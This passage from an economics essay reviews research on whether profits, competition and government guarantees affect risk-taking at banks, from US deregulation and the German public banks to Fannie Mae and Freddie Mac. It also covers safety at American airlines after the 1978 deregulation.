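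Share prices are harder to manipulate than accounts, but they don't show what a bank chose to do. A loss of 2 takes 20% of a profit of 10 but 40% of a profit of 5, so thin margins could make a bank's shares more volatile even if its lending stayed the same. The published version of *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (2023) has better evidence of a change in behaviour. It reports that banks facing more competition lent to riskier firms.

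When two states opened their markets to each other, banks in each state gained both rivals and new places to do business. Bisetti, Karolyi and Lewellen (2019), in *Deregulation, Market Structure, and the Demise of Old-School Banking*, tried to separate the two effects. For each state, they counted the states whose banks could enter it and subtracted the number of states its own banks could enter. In 1991 Colorado admitted banks from all 49 other states, while its own banks could enter only five, so its score was 44.

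For each additional state in this net count, banks' returns on assets and equity fell by about 1 percent, and those returns became 1.4 and 2.2 percent more volatile. Margins shrank mainly because banks had to pay more for deposits. The findings also held when Bisetti and colleagues looked only at changes caused by a 1994 federal law, which opened all the remaining state borders at a time the states had not chosen. They think earlier studies found better results after deregulation because those studies partly measured the benefits of new opportunities.

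They did not use failure rates to measure risk-taking, because a struggling bank often finds a buyer before it fails, and because competition can cause failures even if banks take no new risks. They also report that each additional state made a bank 11 percentage points more likely to become a takeover target. That estimate can't hold for large changes, since Colorado's 44 additional states would push the probability far above 100 percent.

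### An entry rule in the nineteenth century

Deposit insurance covered the banks in all these studies, and competition might have had a different effect without it. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) studied a time when the United States had neither deposit insurance nor a central bank. Each national bank could also have only one branch, so banks competed within their own towns (Liberty Street Economics, *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector*, 2019).

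In those years, anyone founding a national bank needed at least $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people, but $100,000 in a somewhat larger one. The rule used the population in the latest census and did not apply to existing banks. When a town's count rose from 5,900 to 6,100, the minimum capital for any new rival therefore doubled. Towns just above and just below the line were otherwise much alike, which makes this a good natural experiment.

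Carlson and colleagues digitised more than 110,000 annual balance sheets from 1867 to 1904. They focused on towns that had been below the population cutoff at the previous census, nearly all of which had only one or two national banks. The estimates below come from their 2020 slides, *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*.

| Effect of crossing the 6,000 line | Estimate |
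|---|---|
| New national banks over ten years | About one fewer per five towns |
| Loan growth at existing banks over ten years | 12 to 17 percentage points lower |
| Existing banks' capital as a share of assets | 4 to 5 percentage points higher |
| Existing banks' chance of default | 6 percentage points lower |

Loan growth was also lower in towns where no new bank opened, which suggests that the threat of a rival alone changed how banks behaved. Protected banks lent less and were safer, while towns with easier entry had more credit and more economic growth. Only 3 percent of banks in the whole sample defaulted, so the direction of the result for defaults deserves more weight than the exact figure.

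*A comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"* (Calef, Chzhen and colleagues, 2024) tested these findings with different samples and methods. The results mostly held, but some depended on which towns and control variables the analysis included.

### Market power over depositors

Li and Song (2023), in *Deposit Market Power and Bank Risk-Taking*, studied 3,437 American banks from 1996 to 2020. They assessed each bank's market power by measuring how much its interest costs rose when the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate. A smaller rise indicates more market power, because the bank can keep its depositors without matching the higher rate. On average, a bank's costs rose by 0.34 percentage points for each one-point increase.

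Banks with more deposit market power made safer loans and held more capital. An increase in market power of one standard deviation, a typical difference between banks, was associated with a 7.2 percent lower ratio of risk-weighted assets to capital, where risky loans are weighted more heavily than safe ones. In the recession that followed the 2008 crisis, the third of banks with the most deposit market power lost 0.83 percent of their assets on bad loans, compared with 1.33 percent for the third with the least.

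A bank in a wealthy retirement town might have both loyal depositors and safe borrowers, which would produce the same pattern. Li and Song therefore compared single-county banks with others in the same county, and the relationship remained. They also looked at the years after 2009, when the Federal Reserve held rates near zero and banks could profit little from paying depositors less than the market rate. The difference in risk between the two groups of banks shrank in those years, which supports the idea that deposit profits were restraining risk. But it doesn't show whether banks were responding to the loss of current profits or to lower expected future profits.

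Cheap deposits can also be dangerous. Drechsler, Savov and colleagues (2023), in *Deposit Franchise Runs*, point out that the value of these deposits to a bank disappears if depositors leave. Suppose a bank has assets worth 97 and owes depositors 100, but its cheap deposits are worth another 6 while depositors stay. The bank is worth 3 if they stay and is insolvent if they leave, so an uninsured depositor who expects others to leave should leave too. This franchise value gives the owners a reason to be careful, but a panic can destroy it even if they are careful.

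### A rejection of the hypothesis

Twenty years after his work with Boyd, De Nicolò (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from Li and Song in *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*. In a large sample of American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023, higher franchise value, by a standard measure, predicted less capital and a higher risk of insolvency, so he rejected the franchise-value hypothesis for these banks. DeNicolo' and Zotova (2022), in *Bank Risk and Bank Rents*, had also found that higher franchise value went with more risk among listed banks in the United States, Europe and Asia once a bank's Tobin's q was above 1.

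The measure of franchise value may explain part of the result, because it includes the value of the government guarantee that Gan described and so can make a risky bank look valuable. De Nicolò tried to distinguish rents due to guarantees from rents due to pricing power, and found that both raised measured franchise value. One would also expect the result if profitable banks used their profits to borrow more, as Martynova and colleagues suggested, but it doesn't prove that they did.

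De Nicolò found that banks with higher rents had higher operating costs. Banks may therefore spend some of their rents on generous salaries or inefficient branches instead of keeping them as a cushion against losses. His models include the incentive to protect a valuable franchise, but other forces can outweigh it across a whole industry.

### Why the studies disagree

Reviews of this research also disagree. In *Bank Competition and Risk-Taking under Market Integration*, Dam and Sengupta (2020) list two surveys that report a significant trade-off between competition and stability and two that question whether there generally is one. They argue that we should expect conflicting results because studies use the word "competition" for different events.

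Most theories treat an increase in competition as another bank opening in the same town. Most deregulation instead merges separate markets, which adds customers as well as banks. Suppose savers in each of two towns have 100 to deposit, but businesses want to borrow 50 in the first town and 150 in the second. Loan rates will be low in the first town and high in the second. If the two markets merge, the first town's businesses have more banks to choose from but must compete with the second town's businesses for money. Their loan rates may rise, and by Boyd and de Nicoló's reasoning they would then take more risk. In the second town, rates and risk would fall. The same reform could therefore increase risk in one town and reduce it in the other, though Dam and Sengupta derived this from a model and have yet to test it.

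The studies also differ in what they measured.

| Study | What varied | Measure of risk | Riskier banks had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayaratne and Strahan | Branching and entry laws | Loan losses | Less competition |
| Jiang and colleagues | Entry by nearby states' banks | Share prices, type of borrower | More competition |
| Bisetti and colleagues | Entry without equal access elsewhere | Volatility of profits | More competition |
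| Carlson and colleagues | Cost of founding a rival bank | Capital, defaults | More competition |
| Li and Song | Power over depositors | Type of loan, capital, loan losses | Less market power |
| De Nicolò | Franchise value | Capital, insolvency risk | More franchise value |

The effect of competition may depend on whether banks compete for deposits or for loans. Boyd and de Nicoló's argument depends on loan rates, so it gives little reason to expect banks to become safer when they only bid more for deposits. Bisetti and colleagues and Li and Song mostly studied deposits, and both found that competition made banks riskier. The reforms that Jayaratne and Strahan studied lowered loan rates, and loan losses fell. Loan competition therefore seems more likely than deposit competition to make banks safer, although the growth of better-run banks could also explain the fall in loan losses.

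The difference between being careful and surviving matters most outside banking. When margins are thin, defaults can rise and profits can become more volatile even if managers are as careful as before. The evidence that market power helps banks survive is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them careful. The best evidence for greater care is that banks facing more competition lent to riskier firms, and that banks with power over depositors chose safer loans.

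For a bank, the disaster is running out of money, which a wide profit margin directly helps to prevent. In aviation or the chemical industry, where the disaster is a crash or a leak, profit can prevent an accident only if it changes what the firm does.

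## Government guarantees and the German public banks

The franchise-value argument assumes that a firm loses its rents when it fails. This may not be true of banks, because governments often rescue those that are "too big to fail", meaning that their failure would damage the wider economy. Some countries have guaranteed a rescue by law. Elsewhere, large banks may have an implicit guarantee, a general expectation that the government will step in even though no law requires it.

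In the basic example, a firm with a margin of 10 and future rents worth 90 turned down a shortcut that gained 3, because its expected loss was 4.5. If the firm sees a 60 percent chance that the government would rescue it and leave its owners in place, the expected loss falls to 1.8 and it takes the shortcut. It would need a margin of about 16.7 to refuse, compared with 6.7 for a firm with no hope of rescue, so a firm with high rents can still gamble.

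The effect of a rescue depends on its terms. If the government pays the bank's creditors but wipes out its shareholders and dismisses its managers, the shareholders and managers lose as much as they would have without a rescue, and the expected loss is 4.5 again. But the creditors, like insured depositors, have little reason to charge the bank more for taking risks, so it can borrow cheaply to gamble.

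### Cheap funding is also a rent

A guarantee also makes a bank more profitable, because creditors who feel safe accept lower interest. This saving is a rent that the bank has a reason to protect.

Suppose a firm without a guarantee has a margin of 5, so its future rents are worth 45 and it takes the shortcut. A guarantee doubles its margin to 10 but adds a chance r of rescue, so the firm expects to lose 90 × (1 − r) in a disaster. If r is 20 percent, it expects to lose 72 in a disaster, the expected loss from the shortcut is 3.6, and the guarantee makes the firm careful. If r is 60 percent, it expects to lose only 36 in a disaster, less than the 45 it had at stake without a guarantee.

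In *Bank bailouts*, Cordella and Levy Yeyati (2003) called the risk-reducing effect of a guarantee the "value effect" and weighed it against moral hazard. In a 1999 working paper of the same title, they showed that the value effect can outweigh moral hazard if a central bank commits in advance to rescue banks only in certain circumstances, such as a shock to the whole economy.

For example, suppose that in one period out of ten a recession destroys the firm with the margin of 10, however careful it is. Its future rents are then worth about 43 instead of 90, and it takes the shortcut. If the government promises to rescue it from recessions, but not from its own shortcuts, the rents are worth 90 again and the firm is careful. Such a promise is difficult to carry out, because the government must be able to tell bad luck from recklessness and must let the reckless firm fail.

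Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez found a limit to the value effect. In their model, when banks choose how much capital to hold, guarantees always lead them to borrow more and take more risk. Economists therefore can't tell from theory alone whether a guarantee makes banks more or less careful, so they have looked for a case in which a government removed one.

### How Germany ended its guarantees

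Germany has two kinds of public bank, savings banks and Landesbanken. Savings banks belong to local governments. Each serves its own district, takes deposits and lends mainly to households and small firms. In the early 2000s there were more than 450, with average assets of about €1.8 billion. Landesbanken are much larger and belong to the federal states and the savings banks of their region. They lend to bigger companies, work in international markets and raise much of their money by selling bonds. There were eleven in 2001.

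Two legal guarantees protected Germany's public banks. The public owners were liable for all of a bank's debts, and they had to give it enough capital to stay in business. Private banks complained to the European Commission in December 1999 that the guarantees were an illegal subsidy. On 17 July 2001, much sooner than expected, Germany and the Commission agreed to end them.

The agreement allowed a four-year transition. Existing debt kept its guarantee. New debt was also guaranteed if it was issued before 18 July 2005 and fell due by the end of 2015. Debt issued after 18 July 2005 was not guaranteed. For four years, the public banks could therefore still borrow cheaply, but they knew that this would end.

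The removal of the guarantees was a good natural experiment because it came from a dispute over competition law and not from a banking crisis. The banks should have become more careful afterwards if the guarantees had mainly caused moral hazard, and taken more risk if the guarantees had mainly given them a valuable franchise.

### The savings banks dropped risky borrowers

*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) found that savings banks became more careful. The 2012 version of the paper covers 452 savings banks and 87,702 of their business customers from 1996 to 2006. The researchers judged each borrower by its Z-score, which combines figures from a company's accounts, such as profits and sales relative to assets. A higher score means the company is less likely to fail.

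After the guarantees ended, the average borrower's Z-score was 7.7 percent higher and the average loan was 17.5 percent smaller. Borrowers paid 0.88 percentage points more interest even though they were safer. The interest figure is the least certain of the three, because an earlier version of the paper put it at 0.46 points but reported almost the same figures for Z-scores and loan size.

Savings banks dropped weak customers and became stricter about new ones. Z-scores rose by 0.49 among new borrowers and by 0.13 among existing ones. Banks that had lent to riskier companies before 2001 changed the most, as one would expect if the guarantee had encouraged their risky lending.

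Germany had a recession in 2002 and 2003, and banks might have cut risky lending for that reason alone. Gropp and his co-authors therefore compared the savings banks with 877 German banks that had never had the guarantee. The typical variation in the savings banks' returns on assets fell from 0.23 to 0.16 percent, while in the comparison group it rose from 0.14 to 0.29 percent. The recession may have hurt the comparison group more, which would exaggerate the difference, but it can't easily explain why the savings banks' borrowers became safer.

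Creditors also reacted by demanding more interest from the savings banks. Around the time of the agreement, the premium on these banks' bonds over government bonds rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points, while the premium for other banks hardly changed. The savings banks later relied more on deposits, which were still insured, and less on creditors who could lose money.

In December 2003 the savings banks' mutual support fund announced that riskier banks would have to pay more into it. This could also have made the savings banks more careful, but their borrowers had already become safer between 2001 and 2003.

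### The Landesbanken took more risk

*Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) studied the same agreement and found the opposite among Landesbanken. Its sample was 1,578 loans to German companies between 1997 and 2008, nearly all of them syndicated (lent jointly by several banks). A Landesbank was among the lead banks in 412 of these loans. The paper compared each borrower's Z-score with the average for German companies in the same year, so a negative number means a weaker company than average.

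| | Landesbanken, before July 2001 | Landesbanken, after | Other banks, before July 2001 | Other banks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower's Z-score compared with average | −0.10 | −0.63 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Interest above the market reference rate, in percentage points | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.69 |

Before the agreement, the Landesbanken and other banks lent to similar companies at similar rates. Afterwards, the Landesbanken lent to weaker companies without charging them more, while other banks raised their rates. The Landesbanken's new borrowers also kept getting weaker relative to other banks' borrowers in the years after receiving their loans.

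The Landesbanken that stood to lose the most franchise value changed their lending the most. Fischer and his co-authors measured this expected loss by how far each bank's credit rating fell once its new debt had no guarantee. Four banks' ratings fell by four to six steps, and the others' by two or three. Compared with the others, those four shifted their lending further towards weak borrowers, and the rates they charged fell by 0.5 percentage points.

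The evidence from before the agreement is thin, with only 205 loans, 70 of them led by Landesbanken, and the study includes just eight Landesbanken. But the Landesbanken's other business fits the same pattern, as they sold large amounts of guaranteed bonds while they still could. Sachsen LB, the Landesbank of Saxony, issued 15.8 times as much public debt in the four transition years as in the two years before, or about eight times as much per year. The banks that expected the largest downgrades generally increased their borrowing the most.

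Some of the money apparently went into conduits, companies that banks set up to hold investments off their own balance sheets. Sachsen LB created one called Ormond Quay in 2004. By July 2007 it held about $11.4 billion of securities, mostly backed by mortgages. Its capital was 0.3 percent of its assets, and it funded almost all the rest with loans that usually lasted 30 days or less. Sachsen LB had promised to cover those loans. By the end of 2006, Sachsen LB's exposure to such companies equaled 37 percent of its total assets.

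Governments had to bail out Landesbanken from 2007 onwards, and another Landesbank took over Sachsen LB in 2008. The end of the guarantees can't fully explain the bailouts, because Landesbanken already backed 6 percent of the world market for this kind of short-term borrowing in 2000. By 2006 the market had doubled and their share had risen to 8.4 percent.

The Landesbanken also help to separate the effect of franchise value from that of financial slack. During the transition they had plenty of cheap money and still took more risk, as the franchise-value hypothesis predicts for a firm that learns its protected position will end. The results hardly changed when Fischer and his co-authors controlled for each bank's cash holdings.

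### How both results can be true

Fischer and colleagues attribute the Landesbanken's behaviour to the long transition. The banks lost future profits as soon as the agreement was announced, but creditors had no reason to become stricter until 2005, because new debt was still safe. They advise governments to avoid long transitions. However, the length of the transition can't fully explain the difference between the Landesbanken and the savings banks, because the savings banks had the same four years and became more careful almost at once.

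Savings banks got most of their funding from insured deposits, so the end of the guarantee barely changed their funding costs. But they were small enough for a government to let one fail. Landesbanken depended on bonds and lost much of their funding advantage. Investors could still expect a rescue because these banks were large and publicly owned, so a weaker implicit guarantee replaced the legal one.

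The basic example can produce both results. The numbers below are invented, and "chance of rescue" means the chance that the people running the bank keep what they have after a disaster. The shortcut again gains 3 and carries a 5 percent risk.

| Bank | Margin | Chance of rescue | Expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings bank with guarantee | 10 | 60% | 1.8 | Shortcut |
| Savings bank without it | 9 | 10% | 3.6 | Careful |
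| Landesbank with guarantee | 20 | 60% | 3.6 | Careful |
| Landesbank without it | 10 | 50% | 2.25 | Shortcut |

The savings bank has more to lose if it fails than it did before, because it keeps most of its margin but can expect much less help in a rescue. The Landesbank now has less to lose, since its margin falls by half and its prospects of rescue are largely unchanged.

Landesbanks probably also had more opportunity to take risks. They could raise billions from bond investors and put the money into American mortgages, while savings banks had to stay in their districts and did almost no business off their balance sheets. Neither study tested these explanations against each other, so the account above fits the evidence but is unproven.

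### Rivals without a guarantee

A guarantee can also affect banks that don't have one. In *Banks without Parachutes*, Hakenes and Schnabel modelled a protected bank that expands because of its guarantee and bids more for deposits. This reduces the profit margins of its unprotected rivals, which then take more risk because they have less to lose and no prospect of rescue.

*Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies* (Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel, 2011) tested this on banks in developed countries. The 2010 version uses 2003 data on more than 5,000 banks in 30 countries. The researchers estimated each bank's chance of rescue from ratings by the agency Fitch of how likely the bank was to receive outside support, counting the top rating as 100 percent and the middle one as 50 percent. For each bank, they then added up its rivals' market shares, each weighted by that rival's chance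 of rescue.

A rise of 10 percentage points in this protected share was associated with an increase in problem loans of 0.56 percent of a bank's assets, which is large relative to the average of 2.82 percent. Banks with more protected rivals also held less capital and had thinner interest margins, as the model predicts. A bank's own chance of rescue was associated with higher risk only among publicly owned banks.

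These figures compare different banks in a single year, and countries with many protected banks may be unusual in other ways. When the researchers compared only banks within the same country, the link with problem loans remained, but the links with capital and liquidity were no longer statistically significant. In the German experiment, if guaranteed savings banks had been pushing their rivals into risk, those rivals should have become safer after 2001. Instead, the comparison group of 877 banks became riskier, although the recession may have hidden an improvement.

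### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies, combined high rents with an implicit government guarantee. They buy home loans from lenders and promise investors that the payments will arrive. Before 2008 private shareholders owned them, but each had a charter from Congress that new competitors could not easily obtain. The law did not require the government to pay their debts, but investors expected it to, so they lent to the two companies at lower interest rates than to other private firms. Both companies were very profitable for years.

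Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a great deal to lose, yet they held little capital and bought riskier loans in the years before house prices fell. The government took control of both in September 2008 and protected their bondholders, but ordinary shareholders lost nearly everything. So the guarantee, which had let the companies borrow huge sums without lenders charging them for the risk, did not preserve the franchise for its owners. Government targets for lending to poorer households and new competition from Wall Street banks also put pressure on the companies, so this case is weaker evidence than the German one.

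### Guarantees since the financial crisis

After 2008, American lawmakers gave regulators new powers to close large financial firms and make their creditors bear losses. It is harder to establish whether investors believed a government would use such powers. A bank's borrowing costs may rise because investors no longer expect a rescue, or because they think the bank is more likely to fail.

Falasconi (2026) separates these two causes for American banks with a model that uses two kinds of market price. Credit default swaps pay out if a borrower defaults, so their price depends on both the risk of failure and the chance of a rescue. Stock option prices give a separate estimate of the risk of failure. If option prices suggest that a bank is in danger but its debt is still cheap to insure, investors probably expect the government to rescue it.

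The banks' credit spreads, the extra interest that compensates lenders for the risk of default, rose by 0.34 percentage points after 2010. Falasconi attributes 0.28 points of this to a lower perceived chance of a bailout. For a bank with $100 billion of debt at market rates, that would add $280 million a year to its interest costs. The estimate shows how much investors' expectations changed, but not how much of the guarantee remains or whether the new laws caused the change. It also doesn't show whether the banks became more careful, since they lost some of their cheap funding as well as some prospect of a bailout.

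## American airlines after deregulation

Aviation is a more direct test than banking of whether profits affect how careful firms are, because low profits can cause a crash only if someone puts off an inspection, cuts a pilot's training or leaves a worn part in service.

From 1938 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly between American cities and what they could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out these powers over several years. Airlines could then choose routes and fares, and new companies could enter the business. The Act left safety regulation in place, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to certify aircraft, license pilots and inspect maintenance. This makes the effect of competition easier to isolate for airlines than for the banks of the 1980s, which faced more competition and looser rules on risk at the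 same time.

Many people expected competition to cause more deaths. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) quotes a critic, Thayer, who wrote that deregulation "forces many if not all companies to cheat and cut corners". He was claiming both that flying became more dangerous after 1978 and that airlines take less care when they earn less, but the second claim could be true even if the first is false.

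### Accident rates before and after 1978

Flying became much safer after deregulation. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a review of the research, reports that large airlines had 54 percent fewer accidents per million departures in the ten years after the Airline Deregulation Act than in the ten years before it.

Flying had been getting safer for decades before deregulation, thanks to jet engines, radar, better landing aids and flight simulators. Between 1955 and 1986 the accident rate fell by about 6.4 percent a year. Competition could have slowed this improvement without stopping it, so Rose used the years up to 1977 to predict accident rates without deregulation. Actual rates after 1978 were close to the prediction and mostly a little below it. When she added more years for her review, the rates for 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, but she thought four years were too few to show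 whether anything had changed.

The causes of accidents also give little sign that airlines skimped on maintenance, which should have increased the share of accidents caused by equipment failures. Oster and Zorn found that this share fell at the established airlines. Between the regulated years and 1979–85, these airlines' total accident rate fell by 54 percent, while their rate of accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71 percent.

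A 1993 study by Kennet examined maintenance directly, using the complete histories of 42 Pratt & Whitney jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, airlines left engines longer between visits to the repair shop, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. Rose suggests that airlines may have become more efficient at maintenance. With only 42 engines, the study could have missed a small increase in risk.

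New airlines are a possible exception. Barnett and Higgins calculated a passenger's chance of dying on a domestic jet flight, separately for established airlines and for 19 that entered after deregulation.

| Airlines | Years | Risk of death per flight |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1971–78 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| All | 1979–86 | 1 in 7.4 million |
| Established | 1979–86 | 1 in 11.8 million |
| New | 1979–86 | 1 in 870,000 |

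The last figure is based on only three accidents that killed passengers, each at a different one of the 19 new airlines. Most studies that counted all accidents, including nonfatal ones, found new airlines no worse than established ones.

Deregulation also led commuter airlines with propeller planes to replace jets in many small towns. Oster and Zorn estimated 0.87 passenger deaths per million trips on the large commuter airlines that typically took over, compared with 0.60 on the jets they replaced. Driving the same routes was more dangerous than either, at 1.9 to 2.3 deaths per million trips.

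Lower fares therefore saved lives when they persuaded people to fly instead of drive. McKenzie and Warner estimated that this prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose found it implausible that so many drivers had switched to flying. But she calculated that even a fifth of that effect would save more than 300 lives a year, more than the number of passengers who died on American airlines in any of the previous ten years. A policy that protected airline profits by keeping fares high could increase road deaths even if it made the airlines more careful.

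### Profit margins and later accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 to see whether the less profitable ones were less safe. She measured profit by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and taxes. An airline with revenue of $1 billion and operating costs of $950 million has a margin of 5 percent.

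A crash can lower an airline's profits, which would make it look as if low profits had caused the crash. Rose avoided this by comparing each year's margin with the following year's accidents. She also allowed for the number and length of an airline's flights, its experience, its share of international flights and the improvement in safety over time. She treated Alaskan airlines separately because their accident rates were about three and a half times those of comparable airlines elsewhere.

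A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her sample, was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. An airline with 150,000 departures a year would have one fewer accident about every 27 years.

In Rose's main model, this result falls slightly short of the usual standard of statistical significance. It became stronger when she compared each airline with its own average over the years. Good managers might make an airline both profitable and safe, but this can't fully explain why an airline with the same management became more dangerous after a bad year. The comparison doesn't rule out that an airline's management got better or worse over time.

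Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazards such as near-collisions that do not end in serious injury or major damage. Incidents are far more common than accidents, at 87 per million departures in her sample, which makes groups of airlines easier to compare. The table shows the change associated with each additional percentage point of margin.

| Airline size | Departures a year | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
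|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Under 75,000 | 2.0 to 2.8% fewer | 4 to 8% fewer |
| Medium | 75,000 to 225,000 | 0.4 to 1.8% fewer | 2 to 3% fewer |
| Large | Over 225,000 | No clear effect | 0.7 to 1.4% more |

Chance could explain the differences between the groups in accidents, but not in incidents. But airlines report many of their own incidents, and a careful airline may report more of them, so the rise in incidents at large airlines doesn't necessarily mean that they became more dangerous when they earned more. Rose thought that reporting habits probably hid part of the effect among the smaller airlines, because an airline in financial trouble might not report some of its incidents.

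She offers several reasons why profit might affect safety less at the six largest airlines, which included American, Delta and United. They can borrow more easily in a bad year. They also fly so much that outsiders can better judge their safety from their accident records. And the FAA may watch them more closely, which would leave their managers less freedom to cut safety spending.

The record of commuter airlines, which Rose's sample left out, suggests that safety regulation can have a large effect. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules on their pilots, training and maintenance. Their passenger death rate was less than half as high in 1979–85 as in 1970–78, mostly because equipment failure, pilot error and bad weather caused fewer accidents.

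### Why the industry could still become safer

Rose's result is compatible with the falling accident rate because new technology made both profitable and unprofitable airlines safer. Suppose an industry starts with 10 accidents per million departures and improves by 6.4 percent a year. After ten years, it has about 5.3. If every airline's margin also falls by 7.6 points in that time, Rose's estimate implies about 5.7 instead. The lower margins would cancel roughly one year of progress, which would be hard to notice because the accident rate varies a good deal from year to year.

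This may be why Rose found no relationship in her earlier paper when she compared the whole industry's profits with its accident rate. That comparison has only one observation per year, while following the airlines separately gave her hundreds in total.

Deregulation may also have reduced rents less than people assumed. Before 1978 airlines could not undercut each other's fares, so they competed by offering better service, which used up part of the revenue from high fares. Firms in Klein and Leffler's model likewise spend their excess profits on attracting customers. Rose points out that her results do not count for or against deregulation without an estimate of how much it changed profits.

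The accident rate has kept falling. Khadivar reports 1.93 accidents per million departures worldwide in 2021, well below the early-1980s rate for the American airlines Rose studied, although the two counts may define accidents differently.

### Other studies of profit and safety

Earlier researchers had found no clear link between profitability and safety. Golbe (1986) compared 11 of the largest domestic airlines in 1963–66 and again in 1967–70. The more profitable ones had slightly more accidents, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Accidents are too rare for a sample of 11 airlines over a few years to show much, and Rose also found no clear effect among large airlines.

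Several later studies support her. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005) studied 30 American airlines between 1980 and 2002. According to Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, they too found fewer accidents at profitable airlines overall, but no significant effect among the major ones. Noronha and Singal (2004) reached a similar conclusion in *Financial health and airline safety* using bond ratings, which reflect how likely a company is to repay its debts. The largest study, *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (2024), covers 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016. It found fewer accidents at profitable airlines, and also at airlines with well-qualified directors and stable leadership. The finding about directors and leadership again raises the possibility that good management explains some of the link between profit and safety, at least when a study compares different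 airlines.

*Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) covers 120 Canadian airlines from 1976 to 1987. Among the smaller airlines, those with higher operating margins had more accidents. This may be because spending less on maintenance raises an airline's margin. The smaller airlines that spent more on maintenance did have fewer accidents.

In the same study, small airlines with more debt were safer, as long as they still owned more than they owed. Airlines that owed more than they owned were less safe. Their owners, like those of insolvent thrifts, had little left to lose.

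Peter Madsen, a professor at Brigham Young University (BYU), thought researchers had contradicted each other because they assumed that safety rises or falls steadily with profit. He examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. According to BYU's announcement, for every 10 percent by which an airline missed or beat its target, an accident became 7 percent less likely. The 915 accidents he studied ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. The pattern also held for 5,829 less serious incidents.

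If an airline's managers aim for a profit of $50 million and expect $49 million, they could reach the target by putting off $1 million of maintenance. If they expected $20 million or $80 million, the same delay would not affect whether they reached it. Madsen doubts that managers make this trade consciously, but notes that people take risks to reach goals without realising it.

His result is a problem for both explanations of why profit might improve safety. Airlines far below their targets have less money to spend on safety, and probably less future profit to protect, than airlines just short of theirs, yet they were safer. Regulators might watch struggling airlines more closely, which could explain part of the difference.

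### What a crash costs an airline

Franchise value can restrain an airline only if a crash would destroy much of it. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) examined 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. In the 62 with passengers on board, the airline's share price fell by an average of 1.5 percent over the first two trading days. Rose puts the average loss at $12 million in 1990 dollars.

In the basic example, a disaster destroyed all of a firm's future rents, worth 90, so a 5 percent risk of disaster was enough to deter it from a shortcut that gained 3. If the disaster cost only 1.5 percent of those rents, the expected loss would be about 0.07, and the firm would take the shortcut.

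The loss is so small partly because insurance usually pays for the aircraft and most claims by victims' families. But insurers can raise premiums after a crash. Mitchell and Maloney (1989) estimated that higher premiums accounted for a third to a half of shareholders' losses after crashes caused by pilot error.

Customers do not stay away for long either. After deregulation, an airline that had a fatal crash lost bookings worth 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, spread over four months. For crashes before deregulation, Borenstein and Zimmerman found almost no loss. Passengers may have found it easier to switch once they had more airlines to choose from. If so, protection from competition had also protected airlines from losing customers after a crash. But the estimate for the period after deregulation comes from only 13 accidents and is barely statistically significant.

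Rose warns against concluding that reputation doesn't matter. Even a careful airline will occasionally have an accident, so one crash may not change what passengers believe about it. But they might abandon an airline they knew to be reckless. If every airline fears this enough to stay careful, researchers will observe only crashes that look like bad luck, followed by small losses.

A regulator can impose a much larger loss on an airline than passengers do. In 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. The airline's shares fell by about 2 percent at first, which could have been normal fluctuation. They fell by 5.3 percent when the FAA withdrew the aircraft's certificate and grounded every DC-10.

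### Spare money or something to lose

Financial slack is the more likely explanation for Rose's results because most crashes cost airlines little. The timing also supports it. Accidents rose after a bad year within the same airline, and one bad year usually reduces an airline's cash more than the value of its future profits. The effect was also clearest at smaller airlines, which find it harder to borrow.

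Deregulation tested whether firms take more risk when they lose franchise value. In 1978 every established airline learned that its protected routes would soon be open to rivals. The German Landesbanken began lending to riskier companies when they learned they would lose their guarantees, but American airlines had no comparable rise in accidents. Either the protection had not been worth much to the airlines, or the FAA's rules and their own caution kept them from taking more risk.

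The evidence that financial slack makes airlines safer is also incomplete. Rose tried other measures of financial health, including working capital, roughly the money a firm has available to pay its bills over the coming year. Medium-sized airlines with more working capital had fewer incidents, as expected, but the reverse was true of small and large airlines. She concluded that her data could not separate the effect of a cash shortage from the effects of limited liability or concern for reputation.

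Fuel prices offer another way to test the idea, because they affect every airline's costs at once and no airline controls them. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) compared fuel prices with monthly accidents and serious incidents at American airlines between 1990 and 2014. A 10 percent rise in the price of fuel was followed three months later by 8 to 9 percent more of these events, or about one extra every two months. Accidents and serious incidents also increased after interest rates rose or the stock market became more volatile.

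To find out why, he looked at two possible links between money and accidents. Airlines broke more workplace safety rules after fuel prices or interest rates rose, and accidents increased along with these violations. Employees' job satisfaction, taken from online reviews, had no significant relationship with accidents. He concluded that managers' decisions mattered more than stress among staff. But the reviews covered only 80 months, compared with 286 for the violations, so any effect of stress was harder to detect. The fuel result is also fragile, since it appeared only at a three-month delay and not at shorter ones.

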